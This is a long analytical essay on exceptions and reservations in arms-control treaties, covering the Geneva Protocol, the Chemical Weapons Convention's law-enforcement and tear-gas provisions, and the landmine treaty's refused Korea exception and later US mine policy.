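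States had reasons besides fear of retaliation to avoid using gas. Many commanders disliked it because it depended on the wind, contaminated ground they wanted to cross and slowed their own troops. The German army also relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect. Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why the United States held back in the Pacific late in the war, when Japan could have done little in return. The United States had not joined the protocol, but President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that it would not use gas first. According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the ban on first use had by then become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

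These explanations are hard to separate because the same governments had made a legal promise, feared retaliation and doubted that gas was useful. British plans suggest that the promise alone was a weak restraint. In 1940, Britain intended to spray mustard gas on the landing beaches if Germany invaded, without waiting for Germany to use gas first.

Egypt ratified the protocol in 1928 without a reservation. In the 1960s it backed the republican side in North Yemen's civil war and bombed royalist areas with gas. Egypt denied using gas. It could have argued instead that it owed Yemen nothing under the treaty, even without a reservation that bound it only toward other parties, because Yemen did not join the protocol until March 1971.

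Iraq joined in 1931 with both standard reservations, two years after Iran had joined with none. Iraq attacked Iranian forces with mustard gas from 1983 and with nerve agents from 1984, causing tens of thousands of casualties. It denied this for years. In July 1988 its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted that Iraq had used gas but claimed that Iran had used it first. Iraq needed this claim for its reservation to apply. UN investigators had repeatedly found that Iraq used gas, and they never established that Iran had used it first. But no court or inspectorate had to confirm the enemy's breach before Iraq retaliated, so Iraq could in effect decide for itself whether the reservation applied.

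Iraq also used gas against its own Kurdish population. In March 1988 it killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja, which Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured. On the traditional reading, the protocol covered only war between parties, so gas attacks on Kurdish villages would not have broken it even if Iraq had made no reservation. Halabja is harder to classify because it was part of the front with Iran.

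| Case | Was the user a party? | User's reservation | Was the target a party? | User's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes, from 1928 | None | Yes, from 1935 | Denial, then reprisal for atrocities |
| Japan in China, 1937–45 | No | None | Yes, from 1929 | Denial |
| Egypt in Yemen, 1963–67 | Yes, from 1928 | None | No | Denial |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Yes, from 1931 | Both standard conditions | Yes, from 1929 | Denial, then claim that Iran used gas first |
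| Iraq against the Kurds, 1987–88 | Yes, from 1931 | Both standard conditions | Not a state | Denial |

Of the four users, only Iraq had a reservation, and it invoked the reasoning behind it only after years of denying that it had used chemical weapons. The victims' ability to retaliate seems to have mattered more than the legal position, since none of them could respond with chemical weapons when the attacks began. Iran did start a chemical weapons programme during the war, which it acknowledged a decade later.

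### Arsenals kept for retaliation

An army needs a stock of gas to exercise a right to retaliate with it. The reservations therefore gave governments an acceptable reason to make and store gas and train troops to use it, while still declaring support for the ban. During the Second World War, Britain also made about five million cattle cakes containing anthrax, to use against German livestock if Germany started biological warfare.

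The United States, which was not a party to the protocol, also kept gas for retaliation and shipped some of it to the war zones. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying mustard bombs in case Germany used gas first, and the leaking mustard killed more than 80 servicemen. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union built far larger stocks. The United States eventually declared about 28,000 tonnes for destruction, and Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes.

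None of this was leakage in the strict sense, because the protocol did not ban possession. But gas held for retaliation can also be used in a first strike, as the plans for the British beaches show. Other governments could not tell from the size of a stockpile how its owner intended to use it, so they had a reason to keep their own.

### Why states withdrew their reservations

Ireland withdrew its reservations in February 1972, two months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. That convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban possession, and Zanders points out that each party commits itself separately "never under any circumstances" to do what they prohibit. An enemy's violation therefore does not release a party from its commitment. A state that joined both conventions but kept its reservation to the protocol would be claiming a right to retaliate with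 weapons it had promised never to have.

Most reserving states have resolved the contradiction by withdrawing their reservations. Canada did so in two stages, giving up the right to retaliate with biological weapons in 1991 and with chemical weapons in 1999. France withdrew its reservations in 1996. According to the United Nations' *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2004), South Korea partly withdrew its reservations in September 2002, Britain withdrew the rest of its reservations that December, and Portugal followed three days after Britain.

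NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a page it no longer updates, lists 23 states that still have reservations, including China, India, Iraq, Israel, both Koreas, Syria and the United States. The Swiss government's print of the treaty, *Protocole concernant la prohibition d'emploi à la guerre de gaz asphyxiants, toxiques* (1925), marked 18 states as having reservations in July 2020. Two of those, Britain and Australia, had already withdrawn theirs, and the other 16 are on NTI's list.

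Of the 23 states NTI lists, only Israel and North Korea are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. A reservation to the protocol gives the other 21 no right to use gas while they remain in the convention, but it could matter again if one of them left. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 181 to none, with two abstentions, to adopt *Measures to uphold the authority of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2024), which calls on the remaining states to withdraw their reservations. Israel and the United States had abstained in the committee vote, according to the United Nations.

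These withdrawals allow a rough before-and-after test of whether giving up a reservation changes a state's arsenal. Britain abandoned its chemical weapons in the 1950s, more than four decades before it gave up the last of its right to retaliate with them. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stock in 2023 and still has its reservation. Neither country's decision to disarm depended on withdrawing its reservation.

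### What the reservations bought

The argument for the reservations is that they allowed the great powers to join. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all insisted on the right to retaliate, and they were unlikely to give it up in the 1920s, when there were no inspections and rivals were free to stockpile gas. An earlier attempt at a ban had already failed because of one unacceptable provision. In 1922 the five main naval powers signed a convention in Washington that banned gas and also restricted submarines, but France refused to ratify it because of the submarine rules, and it never took effect.

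However, Germany and Italy joined without reservations. Japan and the United States stayed out for more than 40 years, even though they could have made the same reservations as France. In the United States, the army and the chemical profession had lobbied against the treaty. When the United States ratified in 1975, it reserved the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. If Zanders is right that the text already allowed retaliation, the reservations may have gained members mainly by reassuring cautious governments about what they were signing.

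Critics argue that the reservations legitimised arsenals that states later used. This fits Iraq better than the other users, since Italy and Egypt had no reservations and Japan was not a party. But even without reservations, the protocol would have left all four free to build their stocks. The trade restrictions that delegates dropped in 1925 might have done more to stop Iraq, which built its chemical weapons programme with materials and equipment from foreign companies, many of them European.

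The reservations probably did more harm by making preparation for gas warfare look normal among states that publicly condemned it. How much harm they added is uncertain, because governments that distrusted one another would have had reason to keep gas even without the reservations. The protocol did not require governments to destroy their gas or give them a way to check whether their rivals had.

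## How have the permitted uses in the Chemical Weapons Convention been used?

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 filled both gaps in the Geneva Protocol. Its parties must destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. But a ban on possession had to allow for the many poisons that have ordinary uses. Waterworks, for example, disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which killed soldiers in the First World War. The negotiators therefore defined a chemical weapon largely by its owner's purpose, so the ban's reach depends on which purposes the treaty permits.

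### A weapon defined by its purpose

Article II defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its "chemical action on life processes". Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, so a newly invented poison can be a chemical weapon before anyone adds it to a list.

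India's national authority for the convention (NACWC) explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that the test of types and quantities guards against abuse of the test of intent. A government can claim any intention, but treating water, for example, does not require chlorine in artillery shells.

The OPCW text of Article II(9) lists four groups of permitted purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical and other peaceful purposes
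- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks
- military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel
- "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes"

Law enforcement is the permitted use that causes most of the disputes, because it allows a government to use a chemical on people for its harmful effect. The chemicals used are usually riot control agents such as CS, the most common tear gas. The convention defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. A party must declare which riot control agents it holds, but not how much of each.

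Article I(5), in the text reproduced by NTI, forbids parties to use riot control agents such as tear gas "as a method of warfare". Tear gas can make a battle deadlier by driving soldiers out of cover and into gunfire. Troops under attack may also mistake it for a lethal gas and retaliate with one.

### Who wanted the line left vague

The convention does not define "method of warfare", mainly because American negotiators wanted to keep some military uses of tear gas. American forces had used thousands of tonnes of CS, a type of tear gas, in Vietnam, often to force fighters out of tunnels and bunkers. Many other delegations wanted to ban tear gas from armed conflict altogether. Both sides could accept the phrase because each could interpret it in its own way. A late draft in the United Nations archive already has the sentence containing the phrase in its final form.

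The convention does not define "law enforcement". A narrower term might have cast doubt on executions by lethal injection. The American statute implementing the convention, as reproduced by OpenJurist, expressly counts capital punishment as law enforcement. The word "domestic" limits riot control but not other law enforcement, so the exemption may cover military police and peacekeepers abroad. The treaty's wording also left unclear whether police could use chemicals stronger than tear gas.

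### Executive Order 11850

The military uses that the United States wanted to keep appear in Executive Order 11850, which President Ford signed in April 1975 as the country joined the Geneva Protocol. The order renounces the first use of riot control agents in war except "in defensive military modes to save lives", and requires the president's approval in advance. It gives four examples:

- controlling riots in areas under direct American military control, including riots by prisoners of war
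- responding when an enemy uses civilians to screen an attack
- rescuing downed aircrews, passengers or escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the lines from civil disturbances, terrorists and paramilitary groups

In 1994 President Clinton told the Senate that the new convention allowed the riot and convoy uses. He said the prevailing international reading ruled out the other two because they would expose enemy fighters to the gas along with civilians or the people being rescued. The Senate disagreed, and when it approved the convention in April 1997, it forbade the president to alter or eliminate the order. It also required him to certify that American forces could use riot control agents in some peacekeeping operations, even against combatants.

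This condition works much like a reservation because it commits the United States to a reading that frees it from part of Article I(5) as others understand it. The convention bans reservations to its articles, but the Senate did not call this condition a reservation. The Senate addressed it to the president, so the other parties had no formal statement to object to.

American officials argue that using riot control gas in a rescue or a defensive action to save lives is not a "method of warfare". But armies can describe a great many operations as defensive or life-saving, and an enemy soldier who breathes the gas cannot know why someone released it. The case for using it on rioting prisoners is stronger, since they are no longer taking part in the war and their guards are doing something close to police work.

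A second dispute is whether riot control agents meet the general definition of a chemical weapon. Congress declared in a 2006 law that they are not chemical weapons. The American reading has some support in the text, because Article I(5) looks unnecessary if the general definition already covers tear gas. But that definition includes chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation, and it makes no exception for tear gas. Treaties often contain redundant provisions, so the broader reading seems more natural.

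If the Convention's general definition of a chemical weapon covers tear gas, an artillery shell filled with it for use in battle is illegal even if it stays in a warehouse. If only Article I(5) applies, a state could build such shells and would break the treaty only by firing them.

The order seems to have led to little use of gas since 1997. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules were a "straitjacket", and President Bush reportedly authorised tear gas for the war. Britain said its forces would not use it. There is no confirmed case of American troops using it against Iraqi fighters in battle.

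### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. After three days, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol into the building, stormed it and killed the militants. According to a US State Department statement quoted in LatestLY's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing aerosol nerve agents*, the siege left 129 hostages dead. The aerosol and poor medical care afterwards killed nearly all of them.

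Russia's health minister said that the aerosol contained a derivative of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, but did not say which one. In 2012 British government scientists reported traces of two such drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, on survivors' clothing. Opioids can stop people breathing. An antidote exists, but the authorities had not told many of the doctors which drug they were treating. Rescuers also left unconscious people lying on their backs, which put them at risk of choking.

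Russia said it had used nothing the convention prohibited. Its argument was plausible because police and security forces were ending a hostage crisis on Russian territory. The words "law enforcement *including* domestic riot control" also suggest that law enforcement covers more than riot control, so the convention may permit chemicals other than tear gas.

The argument against Russia relies on the test of types and quantities, because a drug that kills roughly 15 per cent of the people it is meant to save is hard to describe as suitable for a rescue. Russia could reply that the militants had explosives and might have killed everyone. The European Court of Human Rights partly accepted this in 2011, finding that the decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life but that the poor planning of the rescue and evacuation did. The court was applying human rights law, so it did not settle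 what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Other governments did little to challenge Russia's use of the exception. Some sympathised with its dilemma, and some may have wanted to be able to use the exception themselves. Russia had not been obliged to declare the drug in advance, because the convention requires states to name their riot control agents but not other unscheduled chemicals they hold for law enforcement.

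### Closing part of the exception in 2021

The convention's members took 19 years to adopt a common position on sedatives, anaesthetics and other drugs that act on the brain and spinal cord. In December 2021 their annual conference adopted OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which states that the use of these drugs as an aerosol is "understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Munitions designed to harm people by releasing these drugs are therefore chemical weapons.

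The decision relies on a warning from the OPCW's scientific advisers that these chemicals can have a very small safety margin as aerosols. An aerosol spreads unevenly, and people react differently. The strong dose police need to stop an armed man quickly may kill a child or a sick person sitting closer to the vent. Tear gas can also kill in a confined space, but it works mainly by irritating the eyes, skin and airways.

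Switzerland wanted to adopt the decision by consensus and asked for a roll-call vote when that failed. The decision passed 85 to 10, easily meeting the required two-thirds of members voting, but 98 of the 193 members abstained or did not vote. According to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, the United States, Australia, Switzerland and 49 other countries sponsored the proposal. Both newspapers' headlines are misleading, because nerve agents are a different and already banned class of poison.

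Alexander Shulgin, the envoy of Russia, one of the ten opponents, told the state news agency TASS that the decision went against the convention and failed to specify which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000, many of them used in farming and medicine. The objection about civilian uses is weak because the decision covers only aerosols for law enforcement. A more serious question is whether a majority can bind members who reject its reading of a treaty. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that the opponents may not feel constrained by the decision.

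The State Department overstated the effect of the 2021 vote on sedative aerosols when it said that the vote had effectively ended the law enforcement exemption, and that countries could no longer use it as cover for developing these drugs as weapons. Police can still use tear gas, and the decision does not cover injections, including lethal injection. It also creates no new inspections to find out who is developing such aerosols. Police very rarely used sedative aerosols before 2021, so the lack of known cases since then is weak evidence of the decision's effect.

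### Tear gas in Ukraine

Using tear gas to drive soldiers out of a trench is a clear breach of Article I(5). Ukraine accuses Russia of having done this on a large scale since 2022. *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* (2026), from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, alleges that attacks became common only after Russia introduced a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, at the end of 2023. Drones drop the grenades on Ukrainian positions. Ukraine counted more than 12,500 incidents by March 2026 and about 14,000 by November. Soldiers needed medical attention in 3,000 of these, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

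Independent laboratories have tested samples from only a few of these incidents. The first was near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. According to the OPCW (2024), Ukrainian border guards heard a drone and then something hitting the bottom of their trench. A soldier who went to look smelled something pungent, and his eyes streamed for about five minutes. Two days later, Ukrainian investigators collected soil samples and a grenade with Cyrillic markings. The OPCW checked how the investigators had handled the evidence, interviewed witnesses and sent portions of each sample to two laboratories. Both found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it.

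In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported on three more incidents and said that laboratories had found CS in grenades from dugouts and in the soil and vegetation where they had landed. In June, its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) described another incident, near the village of Mariivka, in which soldiers shot down a drone and found two gas grenades with the wreckage. The laboratories again found CS, including a trace on the drone's frame.

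These reports are strong evidence that CS grenades reached Ukrainian positions, but they don't establish who sent them. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* notes this about the second report. The OPCW has a team that identifies culprits, but members created it to investigate attacks in Syria. The five tested incidents also cannot confirm Ukraine's total of 14,000, though they make regular use of the grenades more believable.

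In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack and blamed Russian forces. The investigators used physical evidence and a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) explains that the OPCW found that Ukraine's procedures met its standards but did not assign blame. Ukrainian prosecutors also named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which troops dropped at least seven gas grenades between September 2024 and January 2025, but no court has tried the case.

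On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using chemical agents (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). Russia's deputy envoy to the OPCW, Azar Dzhioev, rejected the accusations, saying that nobody had proved a single episode and that the accusers were falsifying facts (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия*). Moscow's envoy also claimed that the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*), but that would not explain the laboratory results. Russian statements have also been inconsistent. Luke Pollard, then Britain's armed forces minister, pointed to a public Russian admission of using riot control agents (UK Defence Journal, *UK addresses Russian use of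 chemical weapons in Ukraine*).

Each side also accuses the other of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The United States accused Russia of using it in 2024 (South China Morning Post, *Ukraine war*). Russia says that Ukrainian forces used it on 6 January and 17 April 2026 (Алешин, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*). Ukraine told the OPCW that its forces do not use any riot control agents. The OPCW's three published laboratory reports confirm CS but not chloropicrin. Chloropicrin is on one of the convention's schedules, so it cannot count as a riot control agent even in policing.

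Russia officially denies that the attacks happened, rather than claiming that an exception allowed them. The law enforcement exception may still have made them easier, because a state can openly make and store CS for its police and then divert it to its army. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026) carries a Reuters report of Western intelligence findings that Russian troops used gas to force soldiers into the open and then fired on them. A ban on making CS might have made such attacks somewhat harder, but a government willing to break Article I(5) during a major war might well have broken that ban too. The ban would also have required every police force in the world to give up tear gas.

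### Attacks that relied on no exception

The worst attacks since the convention took effect involved chemicals or uses that no exception could cover. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW's investigators blamed the Syrian military for attacks at Al-Lataminah in March 2017, according to CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021). They later held the government responsible for the 2018 attack on Douma, according to the UK government's *Use of Chemical Weapons in Douma, Syria* (2023). The investigators' fifth report found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians.

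Some of these attacks used sarin, a nerve agent with no role in policing or industry. Others used chlorine, which Syria could lawfully own for civilian purposes. Syria denied responsibility and did not defend dropping chlorine on towns as law enforcement. Removing the peaceful-use exception would have made chlorine harder to obtain, but no country could have accepted the restriction for long.

The Novichok cases show a strength of defining weapons by purpose. Soviet scientists developed Novichoks, a group of nerve agents. None was on the convention's schedules when someone used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, but its purpose still made it a chemical weapon. Members added Novichoks to the schedules in 2019. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with another Novichok. Russia denied responsibility and did not accept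 that anyone had used a Novichok on its territory, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have since concluded that epibatidine, a highly toxic substance, killed him, and that Russia had the means and opportunity to administer it. Secretly murdering a prisoner would not qualify for the Convention's law enforcement exemption, even though prisons are part of law enforcement.

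### Membership and the destruction of stockpiles

Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. By December 2021 members had destroyed over 98 per cent of this under international supervision, according to the OPCW (2021). Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last of the eight, in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, but the other parties let them continue destroying their stockpiles with extra reporting.

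This total covers only what governments declared. Syria's declaration was incomplete, and after President Assad fell in December 2024 the OPCW began working with the new authorities to find what remained. Britain and the United States have called on Russia to declare and destroy any remaining chemical weapons, including Novichoks.

The law enforcement exception probably made near-universal membership possible, since few governments would have taken tear gas away from their police. The convention also encouraged membership by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, which gave chemical companies a reason to lobby their governments to join.

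The American reading of Article I(5) may have won votes in the Senate, which approved the convention by 74 to 26. Approval needed 67 votes, so it would have failed if eight senators had switched. The protection for Executive Order 11850 was one of 28 conditions, which also included limits on inspections, and it is impossible to know how many votes it brought. Those votes could also have mattered outside the United States, since Russia ratified about six months later and the two countries together owned more than nine-tenths of the declared stock.

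If the concession on tear gas was decisive, it gave away very little. It did not let either country keep nerve gas or mustard for battle, because the permitted purposes do not include military arsenals of lethal agents. This is very different from an exception that lets a state keep the weapon it most wants.

However, the convention may not deserve all the credit for this destruction. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention's clearest additional effect on the two largest arsenals was to eliminate the last 5,000 tonnes in each, though it also brought in inspectors and made it harder for either government to change its mind.

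## What followed when the landmine treaty refused an exception for Korea?

In the chemical weapons talks, American negotiators secured a vague phrase on tear gas, and the United States joined the treaty. Five years later, they asked for much more in the landmine talks, the other governments refused, and the United States stayed out. It followed many of the treaty's rules anyway, so its record helps show what a treaty loses when negotiators refuse an exception.

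### The American package

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, challenged governments to agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. This "Ottawa Process" bypassed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where a single member can block a decision. The Clinton administration had preferred the Conference because its members included Russia and China, two of the largest producers of mines. But the Conference could not agree to start talks, and in August 1997, two weeks before the final negotiations on the ban opened in Oslo, the administration announced that it would join them.

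The draft treaty banned all anti-personnel mines everywhere. Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, lists the main exceptions that the administration wanted:

- permission to store and use anti-personnel mines on the Korean Peninsula
- a new definition of a mine that would allow American anti-tank systems containing anti-personnel mines
- a delay, either of the whole treaty until most producers and users had ratified it, or of some provisions for nine years

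Velin (1997) adds in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the United States wanted a right to withdraw if attacked. Under the final text, however, a state at war cannot leave until the war ends.

The request about anti-tank systems concerned weapons such as Gator, a bomb that scatters mines from the air. One common version holds 72 anti-tank mines and 22 anti-personnel mines, according to TWZ's *Israeli F-16s Appear To Be Carrying Cluster Munitions* (2026). The anti-personnel mines are meant to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path for their tanks. Some other armies protect each anti-tank mine with an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if someone tampers with it. The draft treaty allowed these devices, so the American delegation proposed counting an anti-personnel mine as one if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. Other delegations asked what "near" meant, and one negotiator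 compared the idea to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow".

President Clinton later complained that the treaty permitted other countries' anti-tank systems but not America's. He had a point, because both designs are meant to kill soldiers who try to clear the mines. But an anti-handling device threatens whoever disturbs the mine, whereas anyone walking past can set off Gator's anti-personnel mines, which shoot out tripwires (Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway, 2026, *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*).

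### Why the majority refused

Any change to the draft needed the support of two-thirds of the delegations. African states made up about a third of the conference, and several, including Angola and Mozambique, were among the world's most heavily mined countries. The African states united behind an immediate ban, which was enough to block the United States. Velin reports that Australia, Germany and Spain would have accepted some of the American demands. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to discuss dropping every American demand except a long delay. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, denounced even that proposal. The United States gave up before the conference could vote.

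Most delegations wanted to condemn the weapon itself, without exceptions for military need. Supporters of the ban also feared that other states would follow with their own amendments. Delegates also argued that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban, so there was little point in weakening the text to please the United States. That argument is less persuasive than the others, because US membership was valuable even if no other major power joined.

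Clinton explained the decision on 17 September. In Korea, 37,000 American troops and their allies faced a million North Korean soldiers, and Seoul was 27 miles from the border. He argued that mines would slow an invasion until reinforcements arrived, and that the mines were in marked fields where no civilians lived.

By then the United States was asking for less in Korea. According to Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, it insisted on a transition period, which would have let it keep its mines in Korea until 2006, and on protection for its anti-tank systems everywhere. The treaty gives parties four years to destroy their stockpiles, a compromise between a proposal for three years and requests from Chile, Spain and Finland for much longer. But parties may not use the mines in the meantime, and the United States wanted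 to preserve that use.

### The exceptions that the treaty contains

Parties may keep mines for training and transfer mines to another country for destruction. The training exception has no numerical limit, despite strenuous objections from the Campaign. Several delegations at Oslo took the phrase "the minimum number absolutely necessary" to mean at most a couple of thousand mines per country. One observer told Velin that Italy had elsewhere interpreted it as 200,000.

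Finland, which joined in 2012, kept about 16,500 mines, less than 2 per cent of its stock, and destroyed about a million. Some parties have reported almost the same number of retained mines year after year, which suggests that they are storing the mines rather than training with them. The annual reports show this, but nobody can order a party to keep fewer mines.

It would be more serious if troops laid the mines. Yemen, a party to the treaty, admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines in 2011. It is unclear whether these came from its training stock or from mines it had failed to declare.

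Two other gaps come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine, which covers only devices designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The treaty therefore allows a Claymore, which fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier detonates it by command, but bans it if a tripwire sets it off. Landmine Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by the Campaign's research arm, notes reports that American forces used Claymores in Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010. A treaty party could have done the same if its soldiers fired the devices themselves. Adding a tripwire takes little effort, and no inspector will visit the small units that use Claymores, so compliance depends on their discipline.

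The ban also excludes anti-vehicle mines, including those with anti-handling devices. The negotiators narrowed this exclusion by leaving out the word "primarily", which appears in an earlier definition and would have let a state argue that a mine's main target was something other than people. Dispute continued over anti-vehicle mines with tripwires or other fuses that a person can set off by accident. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross consider these mines banned because of how they work, but some parties, including Britain, have maintained that the treaty does not cover a mine designed for vehicles.

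None of these exceptions allows an army to hold a front line with anti-personnel mines, as the United States wanted to do in Korea.

### Nearly three decades outside the treaty

American forces laid 117,634 anti-personnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, according to *Understanding Landmines* by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. The only confirmed American use since then was a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002, which the government acknowledged in 2014. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and has produced none since 1997. It also became the largest donor to mine clearance. Clinton planned to spend $68 million in 1998, almost as much as the rest of the world combined, and total American spending on clearing mines and destroying surplus weapons has since passed $5 billion. But in 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and ended some clearance programmes,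 according to Landmine Monitor (2025).

The United States did not keep its promises to give up antipersonnel mines altogether. In 1997 President Clinton ordered the Pentagon to find alternatives by 2003, and by 2006 for Korea. The Pentagon missed both deadlines, and in 2004 President Bush abandoned the goal of joining the treaty. US rules on mines have since changed with almost every president. The rules distinguish persistent mines, which can stay live for decades, from non-persistent mines, which have a self-destruct timer and a battery that runs down if the timer fails.

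| Policy | Where US forces could use non-persistent mines | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1997 | Anywhere until 2003, and in Korea until 2006 | Persistent mines only in Korea |
| Bush, 2004 | Anywhere | No persistent mines after 2010; no plan to join the treaty |
| Obama, 2014 | Korean Peninsula only | No production; joining a long-term aim |
| Trump, 2020 | Anywhere | Production allowed |
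| Biden, 2022 | Korean Peninsula only | No production or export; joining a long-term aim |
| Trump, 2025 (interim) | Anywhere | Production allowed |

In June 2014 the Obama administration ended landmine production and promised to look for ways to join the treaty "ultimately", according to Just Security's *U.S. Edges Landmine Treaty Path*. That September it pledged not to use the mines, or help other countries use or acquire them, outside Korea. Landmine Monitor notes that the administration took no steps towards joining. When the Biden administration restored these limits in 2022, it cited the "unique circumstances on the Korean Peninsula", according to Straight Arrow News' *White House announces US military land mine ban with Korea exception*. In effect, both presidents gave the United States the Korea exception that the Oslo conference had refused, much as Reagan had adopted the parts of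 the Law of the Sea convention he favored.

In November 2024 the Biden administration broke its own rule by agreeing to send non-persistent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and it approved a second batch twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. FCNL's *Issue Brief US Policy Landmines* (2022), since updated, notes that the transfer ended a 32-year halt to exports. Ukraine was a party to the convention, which forbids acquiring mines, so Washington's approval could not make it lawful for Ukraine to receive them. Landmine Monitor (2024) cites Lloyd Austin, the US defense secretary at the time, as saying that Ukraine was also making its own mines by then.

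The transfers exposed a weakness in exceptions limited to one theatre. The United States had stopped producing mines in 1997, so the ones it sent must have come from its existing stock. The Obama and Biden policies both required the Pentagon to destroy any mines it did not need for Korea, yet about three million remained. A theatre exception limits where an army may use a weapon, but mines stored for Korea can be flown to Europe in a day. The exception would also have to cap the stock to stay confined to its theatre.

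### The memo of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, signed a memo replacing the Biden policy (Department of War, 2025). He ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days and listed what he expected from it: no geographic limits, authority for regional commanders to use mines, and an end to destroying mines unless they were unsafe or no longer worked. That left the review little to decide on the main question.

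Interim rules attached to the memo took effect immediately. They allow only non-persistent mines, which must destroy themselves within 30 days. Commanders must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, record where the mines are and deal with them once the fighting ends. The department may also keep persistent mines for training, but only the "minimum number absolutely necessary", a phrase taken from the treaty.

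The limits on when commanders may use mines are much looser. Regional commanders can approve them when "necessary for mission success in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need only inform the secretary afterwards. This is a self-judging exception, because the officer who wants the mines also decides whether the circumstances justify them. By contrast, Executive Order 11850 requires the president's approval before troops use tear gas in war. The interim rules also replace Biden's ban on exports with a promise to transfer mines only as American law allows.

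Most of this restores the 2020 policy. Hegseth's closing statement of confidence in his commanders repeats, almost word for word, the one his predecessor Mark Esper signed that year, as quoted in The Washington Times (2020).

The case for dropping geographic limits depends heavily on the mines' timers working. The Department of Defense claimed in 2020 that only six in a million American mines would still be active after their set period. FCNL replies that, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, such mines failed in the Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. Mines with working timers can still harm civilians who reach them before the timers run out.

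The new policy was due on 2 March 2026. A month later, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch was still asking what the current policy was. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. Unless it has adopted one privately, the interim rules remain in force.

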